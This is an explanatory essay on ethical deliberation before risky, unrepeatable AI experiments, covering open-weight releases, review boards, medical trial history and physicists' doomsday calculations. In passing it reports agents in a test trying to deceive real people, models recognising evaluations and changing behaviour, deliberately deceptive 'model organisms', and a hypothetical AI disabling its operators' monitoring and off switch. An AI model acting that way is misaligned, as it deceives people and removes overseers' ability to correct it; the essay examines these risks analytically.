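# Ethical deliberation before risky AI experiments that cannot be repeated

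## What makes an AI experiment risky, and what makes it unrepeatable?

An AI experiment is a trial that people run on an artificial-intelligence system to learn something. The term covers tests of finished systems, the training of new ones, and field studies in which a system operates among ordinary people. Most AI experiments are harmless and easy to repeat. But some put bystanders (people who are not subjects of the study) at risk, and some allow only one attempt because nobody can undo the result or restore the conditions. Physicists, biologists and climate researchers have faced experiments like these, and sometimes argued about the ethics before starting. Whether and how AI researchers should do the same depends partly on the kind of experiment.

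An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers produce it in a *training run*, in which the program works through large amounts of data while an automatic procedure adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that largely determine how it responds. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by writing files or taking actions on the web. An *evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do, often before its release. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment, usually with restricted internet access, that keeps a model under test away from real systems. These definitions largely follow the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which defines risk as the combination of the probability and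 severity of a harm. An experiment can therefore be risky because harm is likely or because an unlikely harm would be severe.

### The main kinds of risky experiment

Tests of dangerous abilities are the most familiar kind of risky experiment. Testers want to know the worst a malicious user could do with a model, so they often remove its protections, which makes the tested version more dangerous than the one on sale. One research priority in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is to try retraining a model for harm before its developer publishes the weights, to see how far the attempt gets. If it succeeds, the testers have created a harmful model. Researchers create much the same hazard when they build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that it can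 be studied.

Field studies can expose the public to risk. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) distinguishes studies that only observe from studies that intervene. Measuring a crowd's density from location data is observation, while changing the words on digital billboards to see whether the crowd moves is an experiment. The experiment carries extra moral weight because the researchers cause the events they record. Mollen's examples include online platforms that vary what users see to study their emotions or wages, and police forces that try out crime-prediction software in real neighbourhoods, where residents may never learn that a trial took place.

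Agents on the live internet can reach bystanders even when no researcher intends it. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test in which agents that had deliberately been given internet access tried to deceive real people. The institute found no resulting harm.

Another case is the first run or release of a system much stronger than its predecessors. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains why a company should regard such a release as an experiment, even if it launches the product to earn money. When there is little experience of operating a technology, nobody can judge its risks and benefits from past use, and some of them will emerge only after it is introduced. Introducing it is therefore an experiment on society, and the company can choose whether to conduct it as one,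 with monitoring and a way to stop. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) adds that no finite amount of testing can cover all the situations a model will meet after release, and that people have kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months afterwards. Häggström also puts the current risk of human extinction from AI in double-digit percentages. That estimate is open to dispute, but the point about testing doesn't depend on it.

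### Irreversible is one thing, unrepeatable another

An experiment is *irreversible* when nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable sacrifice. It is *unrepeatable* when nobody can run it again under the same conditions, whether or not it did harm. This limits what anyone can still find out afterwards.

The phrase "at any acceptable cost" excludes reversals that are possible only in principle. A government could in principle search every computer on Earth for copies of a file, but none would consider the search worthwhile. Compensation does not count as undoing harm either. Under Van de Poel's framework, harm should be reversible, and compensation is a fallback only where reversal is impossible. "The same conditions" means the conditions that bear on the question the experiment was meant to answer. No two trials match in every detail, so requiring an exact match would make every experiment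 unrepeatable.

Whether an experiment can be repeated also depends on whose perspective you take. In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe, eleven months into its flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at any cognitive task), points out that the mission was the only chance for a manager who had staked a career on it, but not for humanity, which lost some money and carried on.

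The two properties come apart in both directions, as these four cases illustrate.

| | Researchers can run it again | Nobody can run it again under the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | A hacking evaluation in a sealed sandbox. The testers wipe the machines and start over. | A comparison of programmers working with and without AI. It harms nobody, but a growing share of programmers decline to work without AI. |
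| **Irreversible** | A trial of a chatbot on emotionally vulnerable users. A suicide is final, yet researchers could recruit new users. | The first publication of the weights of a model far stronger than any before it. The copies stay in circulation, and the world without them is gone. |

The chatbot trial and the programmer comparison call for different kinds of care. The chatbot trial becomes more dangerous with every run, so the researchers need limits on each run and a reason to stop. The programmer comparison poses little danger to anyone, but a badly designed study may use up the researchers' only chance to get an answer.

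### Why there may be no second run

The gravest reason an experiment may be unrepeatable is that failure leaves no one to repeat it. Yudkowsky compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on each bet and, once broke, has nothing left to bet with. His historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. The line left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which French commanders thought would slow an invader long enough for them to bring in troops. Germany came through it in 1940, and France fell without a chance to extend the forts and try again. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would put all of humanity in that position. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests calling a try critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts. By that test, an approaching asteroid is more of a deadline than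 a critical try, since with enough warning people could send a second mission if the first missed.

A failed experiment can also leave people unharmed but unable to correct what went wrong. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could get through. An AI system that disabled its operators' monitoring and off switch would similarly leave them unable to correct it.

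Releasing a model is a more ordinary way to reach the same result. A model is *open-weight* when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes open models, so hostility to openness does not explain the warning. After release, the developer can no longer restrict access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. If someone finds a flaw, a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Users can remove the safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident while retraining the model on harmless data, and one altered copy can spread to many people.

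Although a release of open weights cannot itself be repeated, it makes other experiments repeatable, because outside researchers can rerun a developer's tests and check its claims. (To repeat the training run, they would also need the data and the code.) Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models take serious computing power and skill to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. None of this makes a release reversible, but keeping weights closed makes a developer's claims harder to check, and a fair discussion beforehand would have to weigh that loss to science.

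A test can also change whoever takes it. People who discover that a platform has been experimenting on their moods will be more guarded the next time. A developer can save a copy of a model's weights and test that copy repeatedly, but the same test may not work on later models. If the test questions get into the data for the next training run, the next model's score will be too high, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as data contamination. Some models now also notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that the testing firm Apollo Research saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched human intentions. Testers can and do write new questions and disguise their tests better, but the results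 are then hard to compare with those of the old tests.

The last reason an experiment may be unrepeatable is that its comparison group disappears. To measure how AI affects people's work, researchers need people who work without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has reported that such people became hard to find. In the first half of 2025, it studied experienced open-source programmers and found that their tasks took 19% longer with AI tools than without (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, it began another study with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The developers listed over 800 tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to an "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" condition.

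This time, METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took, by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR does not trust these estimates, because the people and tasks most affected by AI had been dropping out. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks in the "AI disallowed" condition. All of this probably led METR to underestimate the benefit of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away, but it judged from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

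Higher pay could restore part of the comparison group, and METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments that pay more. It is also considering setting fixed tasks, or assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, though it expects the latter to increase refusals. METR says only a minority of developers and tasks have gone missing so far, but nobody can now rerun the early-2025 study on programmers with early-2025 habits. Waiting is usually the cautious choice when an experiment might do irreversible harm, but when an experiment's comparison group is disappearing, waiting can mean losing the chance to learn the answer.

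### What trial and error requires

Engineers mostly learn by building something, seeing how it fails, and building it again. This works only if somebody survives the error and the design can still be corrected once the error shows. Much of the public's sense of danger developed in a similar way. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, observes that trial and error in dealing with repeated wars, droughts and epidemics shaped attitudes to risk.

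The second requirement can fail even where nobody dies. Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what it will do to society; by the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. One response is to predict better. Another, which van de Poel traces to thinkers such as Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom, is to move in small steps and learn from each. Several of van de Poel's sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment apply this idea. They require experimenters to monitor the effects, be able and willing to stop, contain harm, scale up gradually, and avoid getting locked in to one technology. Together these conditions are close to a recipe for keeping errors survivable and correctable. Many AI experiments could meet them, but publishing a model's weights cannot, because nobody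 can stop or scale back the release.

Researchers disagree about how much small steps can help with the most dangerous systems. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay collected earlier remarks by several researchers who think they help a good deal. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment, the task of getting AI to act as people intend, from experiments and ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would leave time to respond. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn something from weaker systems, but he objects that every survivable experiment differs from the dangerous case in the very way that makes it survivable. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars reveals little about whether to trust them with a billion, because they know that only the larger sum is worth stealing.

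According to one commenter, the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Yudkowsky's historical cases show that lessons can fail to carry over even for serious engineers working with well-understood physics, but they don't establish how often this happens with AI. Models that recognise tests are evidence for his view. The clumsy deceptions that AISI's staff caught in 2026 look more like what Marks had in mind. Until someone can measure how much carries over, a successful small trial is a weak reason to skip discussion of the large one.

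### What prior deliberation is, and what it is not

*Prior deliberation* means structured discussion, before an experiment, of whether to run it and under what conditions. It is often confused with risk assessment, approval and publication review. Suppose a laboratory wants to retrain an open-weight model to break into computer systems, to see what criminals could achieve with it. A risk assessment would estimate how likely the retrained model is to leak and how much damage it could do. Approval is a decision by someone with the authority to make it, perhaps the head of the laboratory, who might sign after long discussion or none. In publication review, editors and referees decide whether the paper should appear and whether it should include the method. Their review can slow the spread of a dangerous method, but it happens after the model has been built.

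Deliberation addresses the questions that remain open, such as whether a smaller model would answer the research question, whether the answer is worth the danger to people outside the laboratory, and what result would make the team stop halfway. A group can discuss these thoroughly without having the power to refuse the experiment, and a committee that has this power can approve a project with little discussion.

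## What do research-ethics codes and review boards require?

Medical researchers have worked for about half a century under committees that can refuse an experiment. The committees' rules developed piecemeal, mostly in response to things researchers had done to people. They are the most developed example in any science of deliberation before an experiment, but they were written with patients and volunteers in mind, not bystanders.

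### Nuremberg and Helsinki

In August 1947, an American military court at Nuremberg delivered its verdict on Karl Brandt and 22 others, most of them physicians, in a trial over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Several defendants had argued that no law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. The judges set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, and these became known as the Nuremberg Code.

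The longest condition concerns consent, which the judges called "absolutely essential". Subjects must be free from force and deceit, and must know the experiment's purpose, what it involves and what harm it could do. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent.

Other conditions bear on whether to run a dangerous experiment. It should be likely to produce results that benefit society and can't be obtained any other way. It should be based on animal experiments and existing knowledge of the problem. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and nobody should run the experiment if there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. A subject who can no longer bear the experiment may end it. The scientist in charge must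 be prepared to stop at any stage if there is probable cause to believe that continuing would injure or kill someone.

A laboratory that wanted to retrain an open-weight model for hacking could meet several of these conditions, but it could not obtain consent, because the people at risk include anyone who owns a computer the model might reach. It also could not fulfill the duty to stop the experiment after publishing the model's weights, because it could not take them back.

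The Code left all these judgements to the researchers. Many Western doctors thought it had little to do with them and treated it, as the physician Jay Katz later put it, as a "code for barbarians". No country has formally adopted it as law, but it shaped later rules. Opponents of experiments that make viruses more contagious have also appealed to it.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The first version was less strict about consent than the Nuremberg Code. Doctors had to obtain consent if at all possible, and a guardian could give it on a patient's behalf. The most important addition came in 1975, when the association introduced oversight by an independent committee, so researchers could no longer rely on their conscience alone. The declaration is not binding under international law, but many countries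 have written its requirements into their own rules.

The Declaration of Helsinki has grown from 11 paragraphs to 37. The World Medical Association ratified the latest revision in October 2024, with updated guidance on consent as a continuing process and stronger language on engaging communities, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024). Under the new text, a committee can also suspend a study or withdraw its approval, and researchers should avoid or minimise harm to the environment. The environmental clause is one of the few in medical codes that concern more than the participants.

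### Beecher, Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

Codes did not stop respected researchers from endangering people who had not consented. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, published 22 examples from prominent institutions. In Beecher's judgement, the investigators had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent, as Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017) recounts. Some had withheld a known treatment, while others had infected institutionalised children with hepatitis or injected patients with live cancer cells. One medical journal had already rejected a longer version, and some colleagues complained that Beecher had made exceptions look like the rule. Beecher concluded that consent mattered but that a conscientious and compassionate investigator was the more reliable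 safeguard, and did not propose a review committee.

In 1972 a news agency revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing the course of syphilis in about 400 Black men in Alabama. The researchers had not told the men what disease they had, and had withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The officials responsible had deliberated about whether to continue. In 1969 the government's Center for Disease Control put the question to a panel of doctors, none of whom represented the men, and the panel recommended continuing over one member's objection.

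Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required review boards for federally funded research on people and set up a national commission to identify the principles behind them. In 1979, the commission published *The Belmont Report*, named after the conference centre where its members had met. It rests on three principles:

- *Respect for persons* means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. Consent follows from it.
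- *Beneficence* means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefits over risks.
- *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who enjoys the results. In Tuskegee, poor Black men bore the burden of research on a disease that affected everyone.

The commission also said that, as a general rule, an activity with any element of research in it should be reviewed to protect human subjects. This rule creates a difficulty for van de Poel's argument that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society. If a company's product launch is partly research, it would seem to need review, yet no review board has ever had the job of approving product launches.

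Federal departments turned these principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that the rule changed little until a major revision in 2017, which mostly dealt with stored health data and tissue samples. Researchers have had to comply with the revised version since January 2019.

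### How a review board handles a proposal

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to test whether a chatbot eases depression. The steps below follow *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Somebody must decide whether the Common Rule applies to a study. The rule covers research on human subjects. *Research* is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A *human subject* is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information a researcher uses. The chatbot trial meets both definitions. Some studies that meet them are exempt, such as one in which adults agree to play an online game and researchers record nothing that identifies them.

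If the study is not exempt, its risk determines who reviews it. Risk is *minimal* when it is no greater than that of daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination. For listed types of minimal-risk study, the board's chair or an experienced member can carry out an expedited review alone. That reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject it. A trial in which a chatbot talks to people who may be suicidal would almost certainly go to the full board.

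The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the university, even through close family. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite specialists, such as an expert on language models, who cannot vote. A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study.

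Members then work through a list of criteria. The team must have used a sound design to reduce the risks to subjects. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits for subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The selection of subjects must be fair, with extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure. The board also examines the consent form, the protection of privacy and, where appropriate, the plan for checking incoming data for signs of harm. For the chatbot trial, the board might tell the team to exclude people who have recently attempted suicide and to have a clinician read the conversations every day.

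The Congressional Research Service explains that a board can waive consent when the risk is minimal, the waiver would not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably be done otherwise.

The board may approve the study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot allow one that it has rejected. The minutes, which an inspector can later read, must record the votes and summarise the disputed issues.

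The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. The team needs the board's permission for any change, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate danger to a subject. The board reviews most studies that needed full-board approval again at least once a year. It can suspend a study that doesn't follow its conditions or that has caused unexpected serious harm. American institutions that collaborate on a study must now generally rely on a single board.

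### What the system leaves out

Suppose the same university team wants to find out whether a model can break out of a sandbox. The team collects no information about any living person, so the study has no human subjects and doesn't need a board's approval, however dangerous it is. A company that pays for its own tests can fall outside the rule even when it does study people, because the rule applies to research that federal departments conduct, fund or otherwise regulate.

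Bystanders get little protection even in studies that a board reviews. The approval criteria concern risks to *subjects*, while the reporting rules require the institution to promptly report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others". If the depression chatbot persuaded a user to attack a neighbour, the university would have to report it afterwards. No approval criterion would have required the board to consider the neighbour's safety beforehand, although a careful member might have raised it.

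Another gap is deliberate, because section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations says that a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The only example in the text is the effect of research on public policy, which suggests the drafters worried that boards would block studies over their policy implications. A board might, for instance, block a study of drug laws because its members disliked the reform that the findings might support. The hospital and university staff on these boards also have no special ability to predict what society will do with a discovery.

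Boards may still count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, but they are not supposed to count the harm others could do with it. Suppose psychologists recruit volunteers to test which chatbot scripts best persuade people to reveal their passwords. The board will ask how the researchers will explain the deception afterwards and where they will store the passwords. It can credit the study with helping banks to warn their customers, but it is not supposed to consider the chance that criminals will use the most effective script on millions of people. This is a problem for much AI research, where such misuse is the main danger because a method that works on volunteers can be copied and run at almost no cost.

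The clause concerns only harm from applying knowledge, so it does not prevent a board from considering harm that the experiment itself causes, such as an agent damaging a stranger's server during a test. A board could reasonably argue either way about whether using published weights counts as applying knowledge, because the weights are a product of research but people can use them without learning anything from the study.

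The Belmont commission had taken a broader view, writing that members of society have to recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge as well as its benefits. The Common Rule excludes those risks from the boards' review without assigning them to anyone else, which makes the exclusion harder to defend.

### A dangerous first trial that passed review

The system can also fail to protect the people it does cover. On 13 March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. The German company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by stimulating certain immune cells. The British medicines regulator and a research ethics committee, the British equivalent of a review board, had both approved the trial.

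Of the eight healthy young men in the trial, six received the drug and two a placebo, at intervals of about ten minutes. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount monkeys had tolerated without visible harm. Within about 90 minutes, the six men given the drug developed headaches, nausea and falling blood pressure as their immune systems released a flood of inflammatory signals. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, though one lost fingers and toes. Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated them, described the cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later that year.

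The drug had acted differently in people than in monkeys, and the regulator found no contamination or dosing error. The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff to draw lessons from the trial. The group reported at the end of 2006 that the team could have foreseen more of the danger. A calculation based on how strongly the antibody binds to human cells showed that the starting dose would occupy about 90% of its targets. The group recommended setting the first dose of such drugs by the smallest amount expected to have any effect in people, rather than only by the largest amount that animals tolerate.

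It also recommended *staggered dosing*, in which researchers give a new drug of this kind to one person and wait long enough to see the likely reactions before treating the next. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency added this to its guidance on first human trials. Staggering would not have protected the first volunteer given TGN1412, but it would probably have spared the other five. It would have taken very little extra time or money, and nobody needed to predict the reaction to see its value. The committee and the regulator nevertheless approved a plan that exposed six people to an unknown drug within about an hour.

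Staggering doses protects volunteers only if the harm appears during the pause and somebody acts on it. In January 2016, a volunteer in a trial of a different drug in Rennes, France, went to hospital on a Sunday evening after several days of doses. The next morning, staff gave the other five men in the group another dose. The first man died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. The European agency strengthened its guidance again in 2017, including its advice on stopping rules.

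An AI developer can copy the method by giving a new agent to a few users before everyone else. This will catch an agent that deletes files on its first day, but it will not help with one that behaves well in a small group and badly in a large market of competing agents.

### Do review boards work?

Researchers have measured the burdens of board review far better than its benefits. Lee Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk study to 43 sites in the health system for US military veterans and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the paperwork took about 4,680 hours of staff time. Twelve sites asked for changes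 that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Review boards are not especially expensive to run. Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a typical board at an American academic medical centre cost roughly three-quarters of a million dollars a year, although the range was wide. The larger burden is probably the time researchers spend on review and the studies that start late or never start.

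Boards can also disagree about dangerous studies. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented a surgical gel and a plan to pour a litre of it into patients' abdomens. Two boards refused the fake study, but a third, the commercial company Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. One sting is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a sponsor refused by one board may find another that will accept the same plan.

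The critics draw different conclusions from such findings. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials wrote rules for medical experiments and then imposed them on interviews and other social research, without consulting the researchers or showing that their work had done much harm. He objects mainly to the reach of the rules. The law professor Carl Schneider rejects the whole system in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that research seldom injures people, that boards answer to almost nobody for their decisions, and that they delay treatments that would save lives. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, makes a similar case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) but would reform the boards rather than abolish them.

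Their strongest example is a project in Michigan's intensive-care units, where doctors used a short checklist, with steps such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin, to prevent infections from catheters. The typical unit's infection rate fell to zero within three months. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project was research on human subjects and had lacked proper review, and data collection stopped. After public protest, they allowed it to resume early the next year. In 2011 Whitney and Schneider proposed estimating the lives lost to such delays by multiplying the length of the delay in months by the number of lives the treatment saves each month. This calculation is sound for a treatment that turns out to work, but many do not, and a fair total would also have to include the harm that review prevents.

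In defence of the boards, Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin argued in 2004 that ethics committees can reasonably reach different judgements about the same study, much as thoughtful people do about other moral questions. That would explain why boards disagree over whether a risk is worth taking, but not why a board would demand changes that make a study more dangerous.

A stronger reply is that much of the boards' benefit goes unrecorded. Researchers who know that strangers will read their plans may drop a reckless idea before submitting it, so it never appears in a count of rejected proposals. Defenders can also point out that nothing on the scale of Tuskegee has been discovered in federally funded American research since boards became compulsory. But attitudes, medical training and liability law changed over the same decades, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement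 is due to the boards.

Neither side has a good measure of outcomes. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards in 2011 and found plenty of evidence that boards were inconsistent, but almost none on whether they protect participants. Counting injuries would not settle the question, because a board that screens out unsafe studies would have the same record as one that happens to receive only safe ones. *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (2019), by Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues, argues that researchers should define what effective oversight would achieve and then test whether oversight achieves it, instead of assuming that it works. The Government Accountability Office made a similar recommendation to federal regulators in 2023.

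Most of this evidence comes from ordinary medical and social research, where the danger is usually small and the main drawback of review is delay. It gives good reason not to send every AI experiment to a committee, but it is much less informative about reviewing the few experiments that could do severe harm, which are too rare for anyone to have compared results with and without a board.

The 2017 revision of the US rules on human-subjects research aimed partly to reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators", according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is now considering another revision. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* gives examples that include wider exemptions for some low-risk research and easier approval of trivial changes to a study. None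 of the examples would extend review to bystanders. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the administration, Gill (2026) warns that HHS also plans to redefine "undue influence", a kind of improper pressure that boards must protect vulnerable people from. HHS had not published the proposed text when Gill wrote in September 2026.

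If the department widens the exemptions, researchers could compare injuries and complaints in the newly exempt types of study before and after the change. They would need to start collecting the figures while those studies still go through review.

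## How did physicists judge whether an experiment could destroy the world?

Some people feared that the first atomic explosion and the large particle colliders might kill everyone on Earth, but neither went before anything like a review board. The scientists in charge relied on their own calculations and, for the colliders, on reviewers the laboratories chose.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

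In 1942 about eight physicists were working in Berkeley on the theory of an atomic bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Light nuclei such as nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, can release energy by fusing if they are hot enough. If the bomb made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, the heat might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did some calculations and found such a chain reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

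Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it, so the physicists compared the two rates. When nuclei fuse, they throw out fast particles that heat the surrounding gas. The gas loses energy mainly through its electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and the gas cools.

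At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In August 1946, Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. Where they did not know a quantity, they assumed a dangerous value. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei react very readily and that the energy stays where it is released. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin was uncomfortably thin at around 100 billion degrees, less than a factor of three. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In a fireball that large, light would also collide with the hot electrons and carry off more energy.

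Bethe (1946) had already given the public a simpler comparison. A bomb of that time could heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, and if they reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. A star keeps burning because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot air loses its heat almost at once. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence because estimates of their inner temperature depended on theory. He also wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

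Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote the report a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, although Häggström describes the test as going ahead despite this doubt. Bethe insisted that earlier calculations had settled the matter. Teller was less certain, and told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because for Trinity the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

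In these accounts, everyone who assessed the danger worked on the bomb. Wartime secrecy kept outside physicists from checking the calculations, and according to Bethe, even Compton never saw them. Shortly before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but weapons designers at the same laboratory later made a serious mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which the designers expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium in the bomb would add. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The real margin in the atmosphere calculation was so enormous that a mistake of that size would not have changed the answer,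 but Castle Bravo shows that a skilled team can leave something important out of a calculation even when lives depend on it.

### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above about three in a million, and that the result was slightly lower. That figure is the most famous in this story, and people who want a numerical limit on the risk from AI still cite it.

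No known calculation produced the figure Buck attributed to Compton. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000, when Kent asked about the figure through an intermediary, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Retellings have also garbled the figure, which Horgan's article gives as one in three million.

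The interview is doubtful. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent knows of no attempt by Compton, who lived until 1962, to correct a story in which he gambled with everyone's life, and infers that he probably did give the number. If so, it was most likely his own judgment of what risk was tolerable. Half a century later, the collider laboratories declared their machines safe without setting even that kind of limit.

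### Has nature already run the experiment?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. After some people publicly worried that it might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that fear but discussed another speculative danger, the *strangelet*. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments brought a surge of media questions, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts.

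A strangelet would be a small lump of matter containing many strange quarks, particles absent from ordinary matter. If strangelets existed, lasted long enough and had a negative charge, one might pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine this danger and two others: a black hole that would swallow the planet, and a change in the vacuum of space to a lower-energy state, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light.

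Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied chiefly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued that a strangelet disaster would require several well-supported ideas in physics to be wrong at once. They also used the *cosmic-ray argument*. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, one should already have happened somewhere we could see. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred naturally in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and none has triggered a vacuum collapse. Dividing the first number by the second puts the chance that RHIC would trigger one below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

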